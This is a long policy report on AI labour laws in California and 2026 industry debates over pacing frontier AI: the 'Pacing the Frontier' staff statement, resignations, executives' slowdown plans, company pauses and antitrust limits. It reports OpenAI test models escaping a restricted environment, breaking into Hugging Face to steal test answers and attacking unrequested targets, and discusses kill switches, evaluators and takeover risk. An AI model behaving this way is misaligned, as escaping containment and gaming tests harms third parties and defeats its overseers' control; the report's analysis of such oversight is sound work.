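Two bills that Newsom signed earlier in September went further than any of the six in the table that became law. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) says that SB 928 forbids the California State University from replacing its teaching staff with AI, and that AB 2148 requires public school employees and contractors to be people. Teachers' unions sponsored both. The two laws bind only public institutions. Private employers in California may still replace staff with AI if they give the notices the law requires.

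### Why Newsom signed

Gonzalez credited workers' organising for the result, and Shuler said unions had beaten a corporate lobbying campaign worth millions of dollars. Newsom had a political reason to please unions, since the AFL-CIO's national leaders decide which presidential candidate the federation endorses. But McNerney's concessions on the robo-boss bill explain Newsom's signature at least as much. The version Newsom signed had dropped the advance notices he criticised in 2025, and he still vetoed two bills on the unions' list because he disliked their drafting. Union pressure probably helped bring the issue back to his desk within a year.

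The unions did not endorse Newsom in return. Steve Smith, an AFL-CIO spokesman, told Johnson that it was too soon to discuss an endorsement.

Employers' groups had opposed the robo-boss bill in its narrower form too. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that its "overly broad definitions or undefined standards" would make compliance difficult, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The objection is partly justified, because nobody yet knows what counts as "primarily". But a looser definition would also make the law harder for workers to enforce.

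### Rules before the evidence

Some critics doubted that the bills were urgent. Michael Bernick, a former head of California's Employment Development Department who now works for the law firm Duane Morris, told CBS News in early September that recent data showed "no significant impacts overall in California" on job creation or losses. Bernick said he had never seen a technology advance so quickly, but he advised workers to learn the skills it requires.

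Union leaders replied that they did not want to wait for people to lose their jobs before legislators made rules. Pillion was already subject to one of the practices they wanted to ban. Employment figures can't show whether software is unfairly scoring someone's voice or deciding whom to dismiss, so Bernick's data have little bearing on most of the nine bills, though they matter more for claims about mass unemployment. On that question, Shuler cited a modest Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could displace about 7% of American workers over the next ten years.

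In Congress, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill in November 2025 that would have the Department of Labor publish quarterly figures on layoffs, hiring and retraining linked to AI. California will start collecting its own evidence in January 2027. An employer whose mass layoff results wholly or substantially from automation will then have to put "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of its notice and list the jobs and tasks affected. The state will publish summaries, and Bernick's former department must study AI's effect on hiring.

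These figures will probably be too low. Employers decide for themselves whether automation caused a layoff, and those that cut staff only to pay for data centres will not have to use the label.

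## "Pacing the Frontier": the July 2026 statement by staff of AI companies

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and a few smaller AI companies published a seven-sentence statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories worried about how fast their own industry was developing AI, whereas California's unions had wanted rules for employers that use it. They asked the US government to help build ways to control that speed, but did not ask anyone to slow down.

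In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development, provided developers could verify that their rivals had done the same. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing for hacking skills had escaped a restricted environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test.

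### What the signatories asked for

The statement, published with its signatures and comments on the site Pacing the Frontier (2026), opens with the claim that AI "could help create a dramatically better future" but that nobody can count on this. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns AI could wipe out humanity, thought this far too soft. In a clause-by-clause critique, reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he wrote that some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2% to 20% and others above 90%. He argued that a bridge would be closed immediately if engineers disagreed that much about it.

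The signatories write that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Nobody can predict how much this would speed up progress, but the signatories' main fear is that AI's capabilities will grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems, which they call "a real risk." If models do most of the work of designing their successors, each generation can produce the next one sooner, leaving people less time to check each one.

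Anthropic had reported in June that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it put into production. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of Claude's base models, wrote in a comment on the statement that the models did more of the work every month, including designing and analyzing experiments. Neither claim shows that AI can run research on its own. Anthropic acknowledged that people still chose which problems to work on and that the trend might stall, though it thought a stall unlikely.

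The signatories continue that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. But competition puts every company and every country under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this situation to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. A company gains by carrying on if its rivals slow down, and falls behind by slowing down if they carry on. Each therefore has a reason to carry on whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer a joint slowdown. They can slow down together only by making an agreement and checking that everyone keeps it.

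The signatories' only request is that the US government back international work on "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which they say the world does not yet have. The request does not cover how companies sell or use existing models.

They wanted the effort to build on work that already monitors new models. They probably meant President Trump's executive order of 2 June. According to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, the order asked companies to volunteer for tests of their models' hacking ability and to give the government access up to 30 days before a wider release. Soares read the reference as a pretence that the companies had matters under control. Thezvi read it as a pitch to the White House, which seems more likely, since officials can extend a policy more easily than adopt a new one.

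Tim Fist, a commentator whom thezvi cites, noted that the signatories did not say what the tools would be. He suggested that the government start with more transparency, better monitoring and stricter enforcement of export controls on AI chips.

Anthropic's June paper describes the difficulty of a credible pause, which needs a trigger, a condition for ending it and somebody to settle disputes. Each developer must also be able to verify that the others have stopped, since whoever secretly continued could take the lead. A company can hide a training run far more easily than a government can hide a missile silo. According to thezvi, MIRI researchers working on one possible technical tool found that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if the developer discloses enough detail. An inspector might therefore rerun a sample of a company's work to check that its computers had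 done what the company claimed.

### How the headlines changed the request

Several news outlets misreported the statement as a demand to slow down. CNN's Hadas Gold, in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, wrote that staff had urged the government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up. Notebookcheck made the same mistake in its headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, although the article explained that the tools would make it possible to slow AI "if necessary". Two headlines listed by The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, were more accurate. NBC's referred to "tools to pace AI development", and Politico's used the signatories' own phrase, "deliberately pace".

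This is a practical difference, because the US government could have granted the whole request by funding research and opening talks, without delaying any models. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories. He told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they "don't want a pause" but wanted to be able to slow down later with support from a third party. This correctly describes the joint text, though some signatories did want a slowdown soon.

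Soares would have preferred the signatories to say that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Thezvi agreed with this wording but thought that the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures. "Pace" allowed people to sign even if they were unsure whether the time to act had come or ever would.

The signatories also wrote nothing about jobs, pay or working conditions, a striking omission since automated AI research would take over their own work before most other people's. Anthropic's June paper quotes an employee who felt on some days that "nothing I do matters" because AI did everything better and faster. On other days, when everything broke, the employee had no idea what had been going on. The same paper says a 100-person company can increasingly do the work of a 1,000-person one.

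Of the 70 signatories who left public comments on the first day, only Francesca Surraco of Anthropic named labour markets, which she listed among the risks that called for binding regulation. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, hoped that a collective slowdown would give society more time to deal with economic shocks. A slowdown would probably delay some job losses, but only as a side effect. Under the data-centre bill that Senator Sanders had introduced in March, by contrast, the halt could not end until Congress had adopted policies to prevent job displacement.

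### Who signed

The GitHub user akrolsmir saved the first day's list as *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It shows 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. The site's counter later stood at 1,171, thezvi counted 1,224 the next day, and the programmer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. More than 85% of the signatories in Willison's count had signed by the end of the first day. Metz and Ghaffary reported for Bloomberg, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, that employees had been circulating the petition before its publication.

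Anthropic's staff supplied almost half of the first day's signatures. That evening, Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company's workforce had signed, and thezvi reprints his figures.

| Company | Signatures in the first-day copy | Trask's count | Staff, from LinkedIn | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
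| Meta | 62 | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate |
| Others | 18 | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate |

These percentages are rough because LinkedIn counts the people who list a company as their employer, which can include contractors and former staff and leaves out staff without a profile. Google's staff total can only cover DeepMind and perhaps some related teams, since Alphabet employs almost 200,000 people, but the signatories include people from Google Cloud and other parts of the company. As a share of all Alphabet employees, the signatories would be about 0.1%.

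The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is probably still real, because OpenAI's share would match Anthropic's only if it had about a third as many employees as LinkedIn suggests. Thezvi noted the obvious absence of staff from Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

Senior staff signed at a higher rate than other staff. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of its other co-founders; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta; and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind. Recruiters, sales staff, product managers, a labour economist at OpenAI and a content producer at Meta also signed, so the concern was not confined to safety researchers.

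Some signatories had taken part in earlier campaigns. Leike and Olah had supported California's safety bill in 2024, and Nanda had been the only current employee to sign the letter on the right to warn by name. Dean Ball, who now headed OpenAI's strategic futures team, had criticised the Future of Life Institute's superintelligence letter for not detailing how a ban would work. Signing the July statement was consistent with that criticism because, although it contained even fewer details, it asked for people to work them out. Ball wrote that failing to make a plan would be negligent, even though nobody knew whether the world would need one.

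Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, the DeepMind researchers who resigned in October over military contracts, are also on the list. Liguori criticised talk of rogue models when she left, so being on the list is weak evidence of a person's priorities.

### What the signatories disagreed about

In their comments, the signatories differed widely on how soon anyone should slow down. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) at OpenAI, thought the world might "urgently" need an internationally coordinated slowdown in the near future, "or an indefinite ban on AI development". David Clyde, a colleague who works on the early stage of training, feared every path without a negotiated slowdown soon. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called deliberate pacing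 a "heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that the world might never use.

The statement's supporters did not agree on what slowing down means. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wanted the whole industry to move more of its effort into safety, not to do less research and development. Lauren Deason, a Meta engineer, supported the initiative but said it needed "much more clarity" about what the ability to pace AI would involve.

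Other signatories were wary of the tools they had asked for. Danny Sawyer, a Google researcher, thought that trying to pace AI development could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be "expansive or excessive". Joseph Krisciunas, also of OpenAI, called his endorsement "conflicted" because he opposed regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to their own advantage, and distrusted what any government might do with such powerful technology.

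Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. An anonymous colleague wanted an effort "not tied to any individual country". John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* concluded that signing did not mean agreement. Lawmakers can therefore infer from the breadth of support that many insiders want the option to slow AI, but not which mechanism they would accept or when they would use it. A politician who claimed that 1,134 AI workers backed a particular law would be going beyond what they signed. The signatories also gave up less by agreeing on preparation than they would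 have by agreeing on a pause, which the Future of Life Institute had demanded in 2023.

### How far the workers led it

Some employers signed the statement, whereas every earlier staff letter in the AI industry had asked employers to do something or backed a law that many of them opposed. Sam Altman, whose name is not on the first day's list, told reporters on 29 July that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, Axios reported. Altman had also discussed the "need" to pace AI with White House officials. Soares felt sure that every company's communications team had fought over the wording, but he was guessing.

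Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative, and The Decoder says they helped organise it. None of the press accounts says who wrote the first draft or how much each company changed it. So although staff signed the statement, it's misleading to call it a workers' demand in the same sense as the Amazon letter or the petition against Google's Pentagon contract.

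US labour law gave signatories little protection because the statement was about public policy, but staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had little reason to fear punishment for supporting something their employers had endorsed. Dozens of Anthropic employees still signed anonymously, perhaps to avoid public attention.

Staff at Google and Meta had less public backing from their employers. Metz and Ghaffary reported that Google issued one general sentence about developing AI "safely and securely to benefit society", and Meta declined to comment to CNN. Meta's signatories also took a position that conflicted with that of their chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Swante Scholz, a Google engineer, worried in a comment that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics".

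A reader of thezvi's post doubted that the statement would achieve much, because employees' letters work by putting pressure on managers, as the letter from OpenAI's staff did when it helped bring Altman back after the board removed him. *Pacing the Frontier* aimed instead to change the policy of a government that did not want to hand decisions about AI to international bodies. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that credible public statements give policymakers political cover to do more. Both comments are plausible, and they explain why the signatories needed well-known names more than a threat; the signatories did not say what they would do if Washington ignored them.

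### How the companies and Congress responded

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement on or soon after the day it was published. OpenAI expected that "at some point" AI development might accelerate so much that the world would have to pace it, and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said its research on AI that improves itself pointed to the need for tools to pace AI development, and told CNN that these should include "the ability to slow it".

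Zuckerberg took the opposite view the same day in a Wall Street Journal article, arguing that the important question was who would have access to superintelligence, not whether it would exist (summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, 2026). He told the New York Times that the rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

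Zuckerberg set out the argument at length on 10 August, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He thinks that the main danger is one AI system, company or government gaining far more power than the rest, and that the best protection is to give capable AI to everyone so that competing interests check each other. He warned that any policy that delayed American models, "even by a month", could let foreign ones race ahead. He preferred that companies give the government early versions of their models during training, so that it could protect critical systems without delaying releases.

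Zuckerberg agreed with the signatories about the competitive pressure. He wrote that once AI can improve itself, any company that does not devote a lot of computing power to this will fall behind. He also accepted that companies should "coordinate and adjust" if such a system showed signs of harmful behaviour. The signatories wanted the means of coordination ready before that happened. Song, who works for Zuckerberg, wrote that pacing "cannot be safely invented in the middle of a crisis". Her argument is stronger on this point, because an agreement to coordinate after a warning sign is of little use if nobody can check that rivals are keeping to it.

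Zuckerberg, not the signatories, raised the subject of jobs. He said he could not understand why people who believed AI would eliminate most jobs would rush to build it, and he predicted that AI would increase employment over time.

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced a narrower proposal in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, on 23 July, five days before the statement. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that might cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill was not a response to the Hugging Face break-in,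 since the draft is dated 13 July, before the incident became public, according to Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

The Next Web reported that Lieu had linked the statement to his bill. Campaigners also made the link. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a guide for people calling their representatives, cites the "more than 1,300" signatories as evidence of alarm inside the industry. The signatories had not endorsed the bill, which has a different purpose. An American official could use it to stop one dangerous system, but it would not control how fast the world's leading companies develop the next one or bind companies in other countries.

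The two proposals do share a rationale. Lieu wrote that on 12 June the Commerce Department had used an export control order, which was not designed for AI emergencies, and that the order led Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline. The government had no defined thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a shutdown. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he concluded, and Song makes nearly the same argument.

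Other members of Congress used the July incident to press for their own measures. Moran had proposed in late June that developers be required to report safety incidents. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had introduced the FRONTIER AI Act with the California Republican Jay Obernolte, said the laboratories were "moving faster every day" while Congress struggled to keep up (Nextgov/FCW, *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026). In September, the sponsors of the three state laws on frontier AI appealed for a pacing framework and called coordinated pacing probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

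### Whether China would wait

The signatories asked for an international effort because they accepted that no country would slow down by itself. The Next Web quoted the economist Christian Catalini as asking, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" That objection would be decisive against a slowdown by American companies alone, which the signatories had not proposed. Work on verification would also not reduce the US lead, since American companies could continue at full speed during that work.

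A harder question is whether China would sign an agreement and keep to it. Michael Thiessen, a Google engineer, wrote that China had shown a desire to collaborate on AI safety. Ball thought a deal between the United States and China would be enough to begin with, because the two could persuade many other countries to follow. Alex Zhao of OpenAI was more pessimistic. He expected rivalry with China to push governments into risks like those of the Manhattan Project, in which, he wrote, scientists went ahead with a test despite fears that it might ignite the atmosphere.

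Neither government had given optimists much reason for hope. According to The Next Web, the Trump administration had argued that international rules on AI would hobble the United States against China, though this position might be softening. Anthropic pointed out that earlier systems for verifying arms agreements, such as the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, took decades to build. AI would be harder to monitor, and Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* cites the scale of the computing infrastructure as one complication. Chinese companies also release many models as open weights, which anyone can download and run, and Axios reported that these were closing the gap with American models. Inspectors at a few large laboratories could not control what others did with models that were already public.

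These difficulties make success less likely, but they are also reasons to start early. If verification takes years to develop, a government that waits until it wants a slowdown will not have the means to negotiate one.

### Whether the companies could simply stop

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, responded more bluntly: "It is their company. They could just stop." Most signatories can't, because a recruiter or research engineer can refuse to work or resign but has no power to stop a company's training runs. It is a fair challenge to Amodei, who can stop his company's runs.

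In June, Anthropic had written that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would only change who was in front, and that everyone might be less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. It said it expected to slow down or pause if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The argument depends on Anthropic being more careful than whoever would overtake it, an assumption that is convenient for Anthropic and hard for outsiders to test.

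Companies can also do a good deal alone without giving up the race. Altman said the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios. OpenAI has also promised to halt development of any model that reaches the "critical" risk level in its safety policy until it has better controls. Several outside experts believed the July incident might have crossed that line, Nolan reported, and OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. Sinofsky's criticism therefore has force where a company has already promised to stop under certain conditions, because the company can keep that promise without a treaty with China.

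Employees could have asked for such steps in the same statement, for example a commitment to spend more on safety research or to publish the evidence behind a company's decision to continue. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted stronger transparency within the United States first, covering how companies train frontier models and use them internally. OpenAI and Anthropic might not have endorsed the statement if it had included demands like these.

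### Whether pacing would protect the leaders

Critics also suspected that the largest companies wanted rules that would keep smaller competitors out. The Next Web, which reported this view, called it "a charge, not a proven motive". The statement gives the charge little support, since it contains no licence, fee or approval process that would burden a newcomer. The suspicion is about the rules that may follow once the largest companies help write them.

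The effect would depend on the design. A limit on only the most advanced models would restrain the leaders and give smaller firms time to catch up, while a costly approval process for every developer would favor the leaders. Some signatories shared the critics' concern. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a slowdown put control of AI "into a few hands". He signed because he thought a mechanism invented during a crisis would certainly be a bad one.

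Critics also pointed to Anthropic's finances. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, noted that the company had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock market listing days before its June proposal, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. A warning that its models might soon improve themselves could impress investors, but a company about to sell shares could also lose a lot from an agreement that slows its growth, so the timing doesn't show the company's motive. Such suspicion in China could still hinder an agreement, since Chinese laboratories would have to believe that their American rivals also intended to slow down.

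## The calls for an actual pause in autumn 2026

The staff who signed Pacing the Frontier in July asked for a way to slow AI but left open whether anyone should use it. In September, workers at several AI companies went further and urged their executives to pause. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable. Within days the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, backed some form of slower development. OpenAI later halted some of its training and Anthropic postponed some, each acting alone.

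### Coxon's resignation

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from enormous amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, as quoted in Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). He accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In an interview the next day, he said his worries had grown gradually, with incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in in July adding to them, until "eventually it kind of snapped", according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times.

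Coxon called for more coordination between laboratories. He thought stopping a global race might take expensive steps, such as "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Such a ban went well beyond the July statement, although he presented it only as something the world might need. It would have stopped development but not deployment. Nairametrics quotes nothing from him on who would impose the ban or what would end it. Critics had found the same gap in the Future of Life Institute's letter on superintelligence.

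The post drew more than 150 million views within days, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Business Times. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat with colleagues. Another said approvingly that "Jacob took the group chat public".

Some conservatives suspected a campaign. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) pointed out that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for at most four months, and that The Wall Street Journal had published its exclusive 18 minutes before he posted. The first three people to amplify him run groups funded through a body that directs an Anthropic investor's donations. This suggests that Coxon planned his announcement and had sympathetic contacts, but neither point bears on whether he meant what he wrote. The group chat messages are better evidence of what his colleagues thought, because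 they were writing to each other.

Several people then spoke under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI pursue the goals its makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to "slow down". Andreas Kirsch, who resigned from DeepMind a month later over military contracts, wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Two researchers who had recently left Anthropic and DeepMind asked companies to be more open about the risks.

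None of these statements, as reported, asked for a pause. Workers made that demand mostly in private. Six people told The New York Times that some AI workers were urging top executives to pause development until the technology had proper safeguards. Because these workers published no text and collected no signatures, outsiders cannot tell how many there were or which safeguards would have satisfied them. They were asking their own companies to stop voluntarily, so the request was for a pause and not a moratorium. Some of them joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed, which may be one reason they did not write another.

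### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

Two days after Coxon resigned, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which had begun as an informal side project. She encouraged people who were wondering whether to follow Coxon out of the industry to also ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

According to The Irish Times, the coalition aims to create "stronger safeguards" and to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Neither aim is a demand for a pause. The article gives no membership figure, names nobody else who runs the group, and does not explain how staff would enforce a commitment.

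Workers would have some company promises to cite, such as OpenAI's to halt development of any model that its safety policy rates a "critical" risk. In August the company disclosed that it could no longer rule out its forthcoming Astra model reaching that level because of its hacking ability, Nairametrics reported. Since OpenAI rates its own models, the rating is open to dispute, and an organised group of researchers who knew the test results could dispute it more safely than one person could.

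California law gives staff another way to hold companies to their safety promises. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so an employee who reports a breach to the attorney general is reporting a violation of the law, which the state's older whistleblower statute protects. But companies can revise their frameworks, and many safety promises never appear in one. To enforce those promises, the coalition's members would have to rely on the threat to stop work or leave.

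### How the chief executives answered

In the week Coxon resigned, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company could pace its development, perhaps together with several other laboratories, but that some might not agree, according to people who described the meeting to Bloomberg. He also said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until the industry had widely recognised safety standards. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a signatory in July, had recently written much the same.

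On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors. The other was that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

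Amodei did not mention Coxon among his reasons, and he ruled out what some staff wanted, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He defined it as giving companies enough time to make each model safe, with outsiders to confirm that they have done so. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and he compared the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that extra time would be useful with current models, and that even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

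His plan had three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they could check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law required it.
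- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

The evaluators would matter most in a joint slowdown, because people working inside each laboratory could notice a hidden training run far more easily than inspectors who visit occasionally.

Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Musk quickly agreed with Amodei, and Hassabis also signed on, though Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, wrote that the three had endorsed "variations" of the proposal. Miller does not list Mark Zuckerberg of Meta among them. Zuckerberg had argued in August against delaying American models "even by a month".

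Critics doubted that the evaluators would be independent. Amodei named METR, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI and had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that one of METR's funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic has since hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to the same article. Amodei compared the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators sit alongside a bank's staff, but bank supervisors work for the government, while Anthropic chose its evaluators and is paying at least one of them.

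### Pauses at OpenAI and a delay at Anthropic

On 18 August, before Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios. In this stage of training, a model improves by being rewarded for completing tasks. The company later told Bloomberg that it had slowed parts of model development and paused some internal training because of safety concerns.

On 20 September, OpenAI began a broader pause, stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company said that it now trains frontier models without a live internet connection and keeps testing the barriers with its strongest models. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also now requires a review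 before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before its release.

Both were pauses in the ordinary sense, since work stopped and then restarted. They were short and limited to one company, and the second lasted less than two weeks.

Anthropic disclosed its own delay on 30 November. It had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment work. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair description of Anthropic's commercial risk, but six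 weeks is a small part of the extra year or two whose benefits he had written about in September.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. This is the most direct response yet to the signatories' fear in July that automated research would outpace human control, because it delays the point at which one model can help build the next. But two weeks per model would slow that process very little, and Lotz reports that Amodei called the wait a small first step.

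Amodei remained opposed to a general pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Anyone who shares Hubinger's estimate of a 10% risk of extinction might think that condition has already been met. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi called the standard Anthropic wants rivals to copy "woefully inadequate" and complained that Amodei asserts without argument that careful companies can make AI go well.

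No joint slowdown had come to light by early December. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay happened at different times and for different reasons, and on 30 November Amodei was still proposing a law that would set the pace for everyone.

### Staff pressure and security incidents

OpenAI cited security in its own explanations. The company stopped training in September because a model had reached the internet, and it would have had to respond to that even if its staff had been content. The talks between companies also seem to have started before Coxon resigned. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed on 15 September that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

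Staff had more influence on what executives were willing to say in public, and when. Altman told employees he was willing to slow down in the same week that some of them were pressing for a pause, and Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon's post. Altman had already spoken in July of a "need" to pace AI, and Anthropic had said in June that it expected to slow down if others verifiably did. Coxon's resignation gave both men a reason to say so more firmly, at a time when, as the investor Roy Bahat put it, even the sober researchers were "now sounding terrified".

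The two causes are also hard to separate, because the incidents frightened the staff. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind met to discuss the Hugging Face break-in, and many agreed that the industry was building AI too fast. The break-in may have led Coxon to leave sooner, and Coxon may in turn have kept many people outside the industry from forgetting it.

Amodei's account of recruitment in his second essay is some evidence that companies respond to their workers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have said this. He has an interest in believing this, because it justifies Anthropic's strategy of leading by example. thezvi called it a "cool dynamic" but worried that candidates might praise a practice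 only to seem a good cultural fit. If Amodei is right, researchers can influence a company without a union, by choosing where to work. They would have much less influence over a practice that every company shares, such as continuing to train more capable models.

### Why a joint slowdown might be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that decides alone to delay its own model makes no agreement, so Anthropic needed nobody's permission for its six-week delay. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that each would delay for six weeks, they would be competitors agreeing to withhold better products from their customers.

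Courts treat some of these agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se", without asking whether they did any harm. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the damage to competition against the benefits. It is uncertain whether a joint slowdown would be illegal per se. A contributor to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, wrote that a coordinated pause presents the antitrust problem "in its sharpest form".

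Good intentions might not help AI companies much even under the milder test. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that the law does not allow a defence that competition itself is dangerous. A court could reject the same argument from AI companies that said they had slowed down to save lives.

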